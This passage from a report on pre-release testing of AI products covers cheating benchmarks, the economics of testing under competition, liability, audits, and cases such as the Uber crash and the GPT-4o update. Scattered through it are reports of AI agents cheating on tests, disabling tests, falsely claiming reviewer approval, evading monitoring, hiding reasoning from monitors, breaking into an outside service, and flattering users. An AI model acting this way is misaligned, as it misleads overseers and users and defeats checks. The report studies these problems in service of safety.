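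Other tests have produced much narrower ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions for cheating during tests of hacking ability, where models had to stay within set rules. AISI treats the results as lower limits because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web reports the rates in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

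| Test | Models | Kind of task | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 20 | Ordinary tasks for agents | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| AISI | 5 | Hacking within set rules | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 0% to 13.9% |

The three tests covered different models, which explains part of the difference. All five models AISI tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also took the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. The choice of task also matters a great deal. MIRI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to cheat in about 80% of runs on an early version of one benchmark.

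A model's cheating rate in use also depends on how often real work offers a shortcut, so none of these figures measures it. If a model cheats on half the tasks that offer a shortcut, but only one task in 100 offers one, it cheats on 0.5% of all tasks. A model that cheats on only 4% of the tasks that offer a shortcut would cheat more often overall, on 2% of all tasks, if half its tasks offered one.

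The spread shows that an agent's release is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Each developer had judged its model ready for the market, yet in Gray Swan's scenarios some models almost never cheated and others cheated in most runs. The developer is not a reliable guide either, because Google's later Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

Conclusions about the developers' own tests are harder to draw. A developer whose model has a high cheating rate may not have tested for it, may have used scenarios in which the model behaved well, or may have found the problem and released the model anyway. The tests failed only in the first two cases. A low rate does not prove that the developer tested well, because good training could have produced it. Outsiders would need the developer's own pre-release test results to tell these cases apart.

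Developers seem able to influence how often their models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that cheating is "substantially shaped" by training techniques, not only by a model's ability.

How much a model cheats is also not a measure of its safety in general. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they process, so a buyer worried about that risk would rank the products differently. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

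### Tests built from real usage

The most direct way to make test cases realistic is to take them from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. Serious attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, and some disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't do so.

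Unlike the benchmark scores, these figures are rates per real session, but they apply only to the kinds of users in the sample. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the logs of Zhang's organisation, Transluce. Large developers have far more conversations, but these may contain business secrets, health problems or passwords, and users did not write them to help outside researchers.

Public complaints raise fewer privacy problems but are much weaker evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents and rates 121 (3.4%) as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions went well, so they can suggest test scenarios but can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

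Real usage data also takes time to collect and grade. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes expert feedback after release as a substitute for better tests beforehand that slows down production and takes up reviewers' time. Suppose the triage company has a doctor reread a random 1% of each year's messages, or 2,000 messages. At two minutes each, this takes 67 hours. About 40 of the messages are urgent, so even if the product had caught them all, that would only be evidence that it misses no more than 1 in 13 emergencies. Starting from hospital records of urgent cases would be more efficient, but it would require access to patients' medical files, which are more sensitive than the messages.

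### Trials with users

Bean and colleagues recommend systematic tests with people before any public release of medical chatbots. In their own study, participants acted out invented cases, so they did not have to reveal their health problems and no patient was put at risk.

The main drawback of testing with human participants is the time it takes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) appeared online on 9 February 2026, more than nine months after it was submitted to the journal. A company does not have to wait for a journal, but it still has to write the cases, recruit people and analyse what they did. If it replaces its model every few months, the results may describe a product that is no longer on sale.

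The triage company could pay 600 people to write one message each about an invented emergency. At 15 minutes per person, that would take 150 hours. If all 600 worked from the same ten cases, the company would learn a lot about how people describe those ten emergencies but little about how they describe others. It would do better to write more cases and have fewer people write about each one. A trial with real patients would be more realistic, but it would require their consent and access to their later diagnoses.

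### Outside replication

An outside team that repeats a company's test can find mistakes the company overlooked or did not want to find. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that independent scientists cannot afford to replicate how leading models are developed, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Repeating a test is much cheaper because it takes only access to the finished model, computing time and the test material.

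A test that everyone can repeat can also end up in the training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which protects its results from contamination but prevents other researchers from repeating the exact test. A second team can write new questions of the same kind, but if its results differ, it may be unclear whether the first team made a mistake or the new questions were harder.

An assessor can also judge the company's testing without repeating it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a scale with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry leading". It rates separately whether a company has a process for testing under realistic conditions and whether its model performs well in them. This is faster than repeating the tests, but the ratings rely heavily on judgement. For example, the assessor must decide whether the test conditions "reasonably approximate" the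 variety of the real world (the third level) or "closely approximate" it (the fourth).

For the triage system, the greatest obstacle to outside testing is the privacy of patients' messages. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare illness and a home town can identify someone. The outside team could work on the emergency service's own computers, so that no message leaves them, or use messages from another region. The second option would also test whether the system works for patients its developers have never seen, but the other region's service would first have to agree and find doctors to grade the messages. Waiting for the outside test would delay the launch. If the company launches first, the outside team can still warn other buyers, but the first patients will already have been exposed to the risk.

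## Why a company may test less than it should

A company may have commercial reasons to release a product early even when it knows its test evidence is weak. The argument is that testing delays revenue, other people bear part of the harm from failures, buyers cannot see how well a company tested, and rivals gain from its delay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out an early version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than the public, and often the companies themselves, would prefer.

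A company tests too little if it stops when the harm another week of testing would prevent outweighs the expense and delay for everyone affected. By this definition, a company can release a product with known faults and still have tested it enough.

### The four claims

Some tests hardly delay a launch. A doctor can grade the triage company's 600 urgent messages in 20 hours while other work continues. A six-month silent trial reduces revenue, because few customers will pay full price for a system that does not yet control the queue. A late company also loses its head start. Askell and colleagues note that a pioneer can make it hard for customers to switch and can secure scarce data, hardware and researchers. But they also cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the pioneer's work and know more about the market. They therefore limit their analysis to markets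 where being first is at least moderately valuable.

Others clearly bear part of the harm from the triage system. A patient with a heart attack who waits too long suffers the consequences, and the company may never hear of it. The company's wealth also limits what it can pay. If it has €10 million and causes €40 million of damage, it can cover at most a quarter unless it has insurance.

Buyers often cannot tell a good test from a poor one. Suppose two triage companies advertise that their systems missed no emergencies in testing, but one tested 600 urgent messages and the other 100. The first result is compatible with up to 20 missed emergencies a year and the second with up to 120, but the claims look identical to a buyer who does not ask how many messages were tested. So the company that tested more has trouble charging more. Companies can also misjudge their own products. Askell and colleagues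 warn that because neural networks are hard to interpret, an overconfident developer may underinvest in safety without meaning to.

Rivals make delay more expensive. The company loses six weeks of revenue if an emergency service waits six weeks for the triage system, but five years of revenue if the service signs a five-year contract with a competitor instead.

### A model of when testing stops

Consider a larger company, for which each week of delay costs c = €1 million. Let H be the expected harm if it releases its product untested, and suppose that after t weeks of testing and repairs the expected harm has fallen to H·exp(−t/τ). The constant τ describes how fast testing works: every τ weeks, the remaining harm falls by 63%. If the company bears a share s of the harm, its total cost is

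K(t) = c·t + s·H·exp(−t/τ)

The company continues as long as another week saves it more than c. At time t, testing saves it (sH/τ)·exp(−t/τ) per week, which equals c when

t = τ·ln(sH/(cτ))

If this is negative, the company releases the product at once. The table shows the results for H = €40 million and τ = 4 weeks.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Delay costs €1 million a week | Delay costs €3 million a week |
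|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 weeks; €16 million of harm remains | No testing; €40 million remains |
| 50% | 6.4 weeks; €8 million remains | 2.0 weeks; €24 million remains |
| 100% | 9.2 weeks; €4 million remains | 4.8 weeks; €12 million remains |

If testing costs €1 million a week, a company that bears a quarter of the harm stops testing after 3.7 weeks. Continuing to 9.2 weeks would leave the company about €2.5 million worse off but would spare other people €9 million in harm.

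If competition raises the cost of delay to €3 million a week, the same company does not test at all. One week of testing would reduce the expected harm by €8.8 million, but the company's quarter of that is only €2.2 million. The extra €2 million a week that the company would lose goes to a rival, so it is not a cost to society as a whole. Even a company that bore all the harm would therefore test too little, stopping after 4.8 weeks when 9.2 would still be best for society.

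Halving the company's share of the harm, doubling the cost of delay, and underestimating the danger by half each shorten testing by τ·ln 2, or 2.8 weeks, as long as the company still tests at all. The harm that remains at release is cτ/s, which does not depend on H. A company therefore tests a more dangerous product for longer, but stops at the same level of remaining harm.

The exponential curve is probably too optimistic, because the remaining faults get harder to find as testing continues. If the expected harm fell more slowly, as H/(1 + t/τ), a company facing a cost of €1 million a week would test for 8.6 weeks if it bore all the harm and 2.3 weeks if it bore a quarter. At €3 million a week, a company that bore a quarter of the harm would again not test at all.

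A more serious omission is the benefit that users lose while they wait. In the earlier example, the triage system would cut the number of urgent patients who wait too long from 100 a year to 20, so a month's delay would leave about seven more patients waiting too long.

Suppose users of the larger company's product lose a benefit worth B for each week of delay, on top of the company's own loss of €1 million. The best testing time is then τ·ln(H/((c + B)τ)). If B is €3 million, this is 3.7 weeks, the same time a company that bears a quarter of the harm would choose anyway. If B is larger, a company that bears a quarter of the harm tests too long. Companies therefore test too little only if the harm they do not pay for outweighs the benefits they do not earn from. This is plausible for a product that is only slightly better than what people already use, but less so for one that replaces a dangerous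 procedure.

The model also omits testing after launch. A company that can find faults cheaply once the product is in use has less reason to look for them beforehand, unless it releases the product to a small group first and can withdraw it quickly.

### Races between developers

The model above treats the cost of delay as fixed, but in a race it depends on how much the rivals test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they do not mind a rival's success at all, to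 1, where they find it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level times e. But the team wins one race in n on average, so its own chance of causing a disaster rises by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

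safety level = µ/(e·n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, the safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The formulas in the paper give these results for µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
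| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five increases the danger in every column. More enmity also increases it, except between two teams that know nothing about capabilities, where the danger stays at zero. But extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

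Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities, which public benchmark rankings provide, makes the race more dangerous. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to lower its safety level to stay ahead. This finding is not an argument against publishing safety test results, because buyers can use them to choose the safer product.

In this model, competition alone is enough to make the winner cut corners, even though it suffers from a disaster as much as anyone. But the model has only one winner, whereas several triage companies can sell their products at the same time. A late one still earns something, so it has less incentive to take risks. Askell and colleagues consider a race with no definite end more realistic. Each company that cuts back on safety to get ahead gives the others a reason to do the same. They end up in roughly the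 same positions as if all had been careful, but with riskier products. Both papers reason from assumptions and don't measure how much companies actually test.

### Reputation and demanding customers

A company that expects to sell for many years effectively bears a larger share of the harm its product causes, because failures damage its reputation. Business customers can also demand evidence. An emergency service could require 600 graded messages in its call for tenders, or run its own trial. If the company sells the same version to everyone, one demanding customer protects the others too. The European Commission has remarked that companies must make sure their products work anyway, which implies that much of the testing would happen without a legal duty.

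This objection is strong for failures that buyers can easily notice. Suppose an emergency service tries out a triage system on 100 urgent messages before it signs. If the system misses 1 in 10, the service is almost certain to see a failure. If it misses 1 in 200, the chance is 39%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 10%. A company has to fix the frequent failures to make a sale, but customers may not discover the rare ones for years, if at all. Users of a consumer chatbot have even less opportunity to check.

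Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. So competition does not always reduce testing, but reputation may not be enough without regulation and liability.

Companies also consist of people who care about more than profit, and Askell and colleagues call the profit-only company a worst case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how such motives can spread. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and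 believes it can counteract a race to the bottom, which he considers "very real". He is describing his own company's strategy, and it works only for practices that recruits or customers can see. They can see a published policy, but usually not how many tests failed before a release.

Anthropic's recent behaviour also does not fit the simple model well. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new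 advanced models. A company that minimised only its own short-term costs would probably have done neither. However, Lotz notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for caution may have been particularly valuable.

### What developers promise if rivals are less careful

Several developers have written safety policies for the most severe risks from their general-purpose models. These policies show how companies address the concern that a careful developer may fall behind its competitors, though they do not cover ordinary product failures such as a misranked message.

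Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0. According to Semafor, an executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection.

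Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does so because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the policy argues, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, from July, was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December 2026.

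An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the model's catastrophic risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will at least match their protections, even if that requires a delay. If a competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

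The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a close competitor has weak protections, the situation in which the race models predict the strongest pressure. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to the company when it has the most to lose by waiting.

OpenAI adopted a more explicit clause when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation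 of its approach to the most serious risks.

The main argument for such clauses is that withholding a model protects few people if a similar, less protected one is already available. But every developer can reason this way. Suppose five developers each offer a model with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Withdrawing any one model would only reduce the total annual risk from about 5% to about 4%. If all five developers keep their models available for this reason, the risk stays at about 5%.

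Anthropic's policy places some limits on this reasoning. When the company justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other developers' models, it must compare its protections with theirs and explain the benefits of continuing. If the argument plays a major role, the company needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee it. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

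Competitor clauses can also support cooperation. Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more readily when they lose little by being careful alone and when careless rivals gain little. A company that can loosen its rules in response to a careless rival risks less by starting out careful, and the rival can expect a smaller lead. This works only if developers can judge each other's safeguards accurately. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance a year of wrongly concluding that a rival had dropped its safeguards, there would be a 41% chance each year that at least one made this mistake. That developer might then loosen its own rules and give the others a real reason to follow.

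### Liability for defective products

Companies would test longer if they had to pay for more of the harm their products cause. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes them do so for some kinds of harm. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

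The Directive makes both easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test reports. The court must presume a defect if the company does not comply, or if the product violates binding safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It cannot rely on its own failure to look for the defect, so this defence gives it no reason to avoid testing.

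Suppose ten patients a year suffer similar harm because the triage system ranked them too low. Four learn what happened, and two win compensation. The company then pays for about 20% of the harm. If the new rules help all four to win, its share rises to 40%. In the model for the larger company, that rise adds 2.8 weeks of testing if delay costs €1 million a week. If delay costs €3 million a week, testing goes from none to just over a week.

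The largest obstacle is still that patients have to learn of the ranking and show that the delay, not the illness, caused the damage. Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test if the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same premium. The Directive changes little for products such as CV-sorting tools, because it covers death, injury, and certain damage to property and data, and a wrongly rejected job applicant usually suffers none of these.

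The Directive does apply to systems that the AI Act's testing rules don't cover. A triage system that comes onto the market in 2027 can be exempt from the high-risk requirements, but its manufacturer is already liable for injuries it causes.

### Compulsory testing

A legal duty to test sets a minimum and can also reduce the cost of delay. If every company has to test for the same time, none loses customers to a faster rival. In the model, this could bring the cost of delay back from €3 million to €1 million a week. A company that bears a quarter of the harm would then test for 3.7 weeks instead of not at all. A compulsory period of four weeks would reduce the expected harm from €40 million to €14.7 million.

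A minimum testing period does not guarantee a good test, since a company can spend four weeks on easy cases. The AI Act requires testing but lets the provider set the threshold, so a company under pressure to release early may choose a lax one. Askell and colleagues also warn that companies can move to countries with weaker rules, though any company selling in the EU must meet its requirements wherever it is based.

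Faster testing would help even without new rules. Suppose better tools halved τ from four weeks to two. If delay cost €3 million a week, the company would test for one week instead of not testing, and the expected harm would fall from €40 million to €24 million. At €1 million a week, it would stop after 3.2 weeks, slightly earlier than before, but the remaining expected harm would be €8 million instead of €16 million. Shared test collections and independent evaluators available at short notice could speed up testing in this way.

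### Outside audits

Buyers cannot see how well a company tested its product, but an audit can address this problem. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

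In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the audit standards. A company could pick a firm likely to interpret vague standards generously.

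An auditor can also lose a client by being strict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules for the profession, but auditors do have this conflict of interest.

Anthropic's policy includes some safeguards to keep external reviewers independent. They must not have a financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies. They can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. However, the policy automatically requires a full review only when a risk report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review, which may be private or cover only parts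 of the report. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can release a model without waiting for them, though their criticism can damage its reputation afterwards.

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. He says that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators and that the White House accord advocates similar steps. On-site evaluators could see failed tests and last-minute changes that a finished report might leave out. Whether this leads to more testing depends on what the evaluators may publish and whether anyone can use it to stop a release. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own procedure would approve the triage company's test of 100 messages as readily as one of 600.

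## What is known about testing under commercial pressure

The argument that companies test too little when delay is expensive has so far relied on assumed costs. Evidence from real products varies in quality. Official investigators can demand documents and question witnesses. Companies know their own decisions best but choose what to publish, and most insiders who talk to journalists are anonymous. Statistical studies can cover hundreds of products but cannot show why a company stopped testing.

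Even a well-documented failure does not prove that commercial pressure caused it, because companies also test badly out of ignorance or habit. More testing may not have helped either, since a longer test does not always find more faults and can still miss one that nobody thought to look for.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it finally determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to once a crash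 was unavoidable. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, and she was looking down towards her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors and blamed both on an "inadequate safety culture". It also mentioned the pedestrian's behaviour and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

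The NTSB did not list commercial pressure among the causes of the crash, but one fact it reported suggests that such pressure may have played a part. In autumn 2017, Uber began running its test cars with one operator instead of two. Uber told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. A competitor, Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

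Journalists found more direct signs of pressure. *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* (Matousek) summarises a New York Times report that the cars were struggling to meet internal goals and that employees were anxious about a test ride planned for the chief executive in April. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* (Matousek and Bort) reports, based on employees and documents, that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager raised concerns days before the crash. These accounts make pressure a plausible cause, but they are weaker evidence than the official findings.

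A test with a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk would very probably have found the fault, because the software did not account for people crossing there. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber already had a closed course with motorised dummies, where it taught operators to watch for jaywalkers. Running the software against the same dummies could have exposed the problem. After the crash, Uber simulated it with newer software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. However, Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers had already studied the crash.

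Uber was still testing its cars when the crash happened and had not launched a product. The case is therefore better evidence about how early a company may move its tests to public roads than about how long companies test before a release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them, for instance by fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

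Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users while the others kept the old one, those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, and it now considers this "the wrong call".

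More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose 60% of the users in an A/B test prefer the flattering version. With 1,000 users the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. The larger test would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely. A test for sycophancy would probably have revealed the problem, which OpenAI noticed within two days of the update reaching all users.

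OpenAI mentions neither a deadline nor a competitor, so there is no evidence that haste caused this failure. Commercial interest may have contributed in another way, since happy users are good for business. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then let users' reactions decide the launch. Afterwards the company promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, a trial with volunteers.

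This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, so outsiders cannot check what it leaves out. The admission that testers had doubts is credible because it makes the company look worse.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The original launch of GPT-4o, in May 2024, had already led to complaints about rushed testing. It was OpenAI's first big opportunity to use its new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that, according to three people, members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers completed them in one week.

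OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had prepared by practising the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

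Both sides agree that the tests took one week and that the launch date made the timing tight. This is good evidence that a commercial schedule can shorten a test, but not that the week was too short to find a fault. Employees expected the model to pass, and the article does not describe a danger that the testers missed. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, outside red-teamers had also been working on versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of published testing times, quotes the relevant passage.

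In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than before, in an article reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for the newer o3 model. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

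One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. This is the most direct evidence that longer testing can find more. Suppose a dangerous capability takes testers 60 days to find on average, and their chance of finding it stays the same each day until they do. They would then have an 11% chance of finding it within a week and a 37% chance within four weeks.

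OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed. If automation made testers four times as fast, one week would give them the same 37% chance that four weeks did before, but only if the automated tests can find the same kinds of problem. A person who has spent two months with a model may have learned to ask questions that the automated tests don't include.

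The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done too little of one expensive kind of test, which involves training special versions of its models for dangerous tasks to see how much help a determined user could get from them. OpenAI had committed to these tests but, according to the newspaper, had run them only in a limited way, with an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that there was no agreed method for these tests and that it was confident in its own.

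A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing earlier versions of its models instead of the final ones. OpenAI called the versions "basically identical". That could well be true in most cases, but the sycophantic update shows that changes which each look harmless can together make a model behave differently.

At least one tester had longer than the claimed "days". The evaluator METR had about three weeks to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to miclchen, though that is still much less than six months.

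### Employees who doubt that their models are safe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the risks.

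An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It pointed out that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Given the number of sources, the concern is probably widespread among the staff involved. But the sources were describing a decision their companies had not yet made, so their fears are not evidence that pressure has already led to an unsafe release of these models. Longer tests might not reassure them. They told Mills that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors. If a model can deceive its testers, a clean result is weak evidence of safety, even after a long test.

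Keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee safety. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy called for pausing their development.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety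 concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. The dispute is about the handling of information, so it does not show that OpenAI cut a test short. It could still affect what people learn about testing, because much of the evidence comes from employees and evaluators. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, fewer employees will report a rushed test.

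### How much time outside evaluators get

Published testing times are easier to check than anonymous complaints. The table lists times, collected by miclchen, that evaluators or developers reported for models released in 2025 and early 2026. Besides METR and the UK's AISI, the evaluators are AISI's American counterpart CAISI, the safety lab Apollo Research, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

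| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
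| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model compiled the collection and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong, but other sources confirm several. METR reported that it received a version of GPT-4.5 one week before the release, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives one week for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger weakness is that many developers do not publish these times, so the table may not represent the industry.

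None of the evaluators reported working for the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it could access four weeks before release. The short periods do not prove that anyone broke the Code, because some of the models came out before it, some later ones may have qualified for an exemption, and the developers' own teams may have tested for longer. The Commission also could not enforce the rules for models until August 2026, after all these releases.

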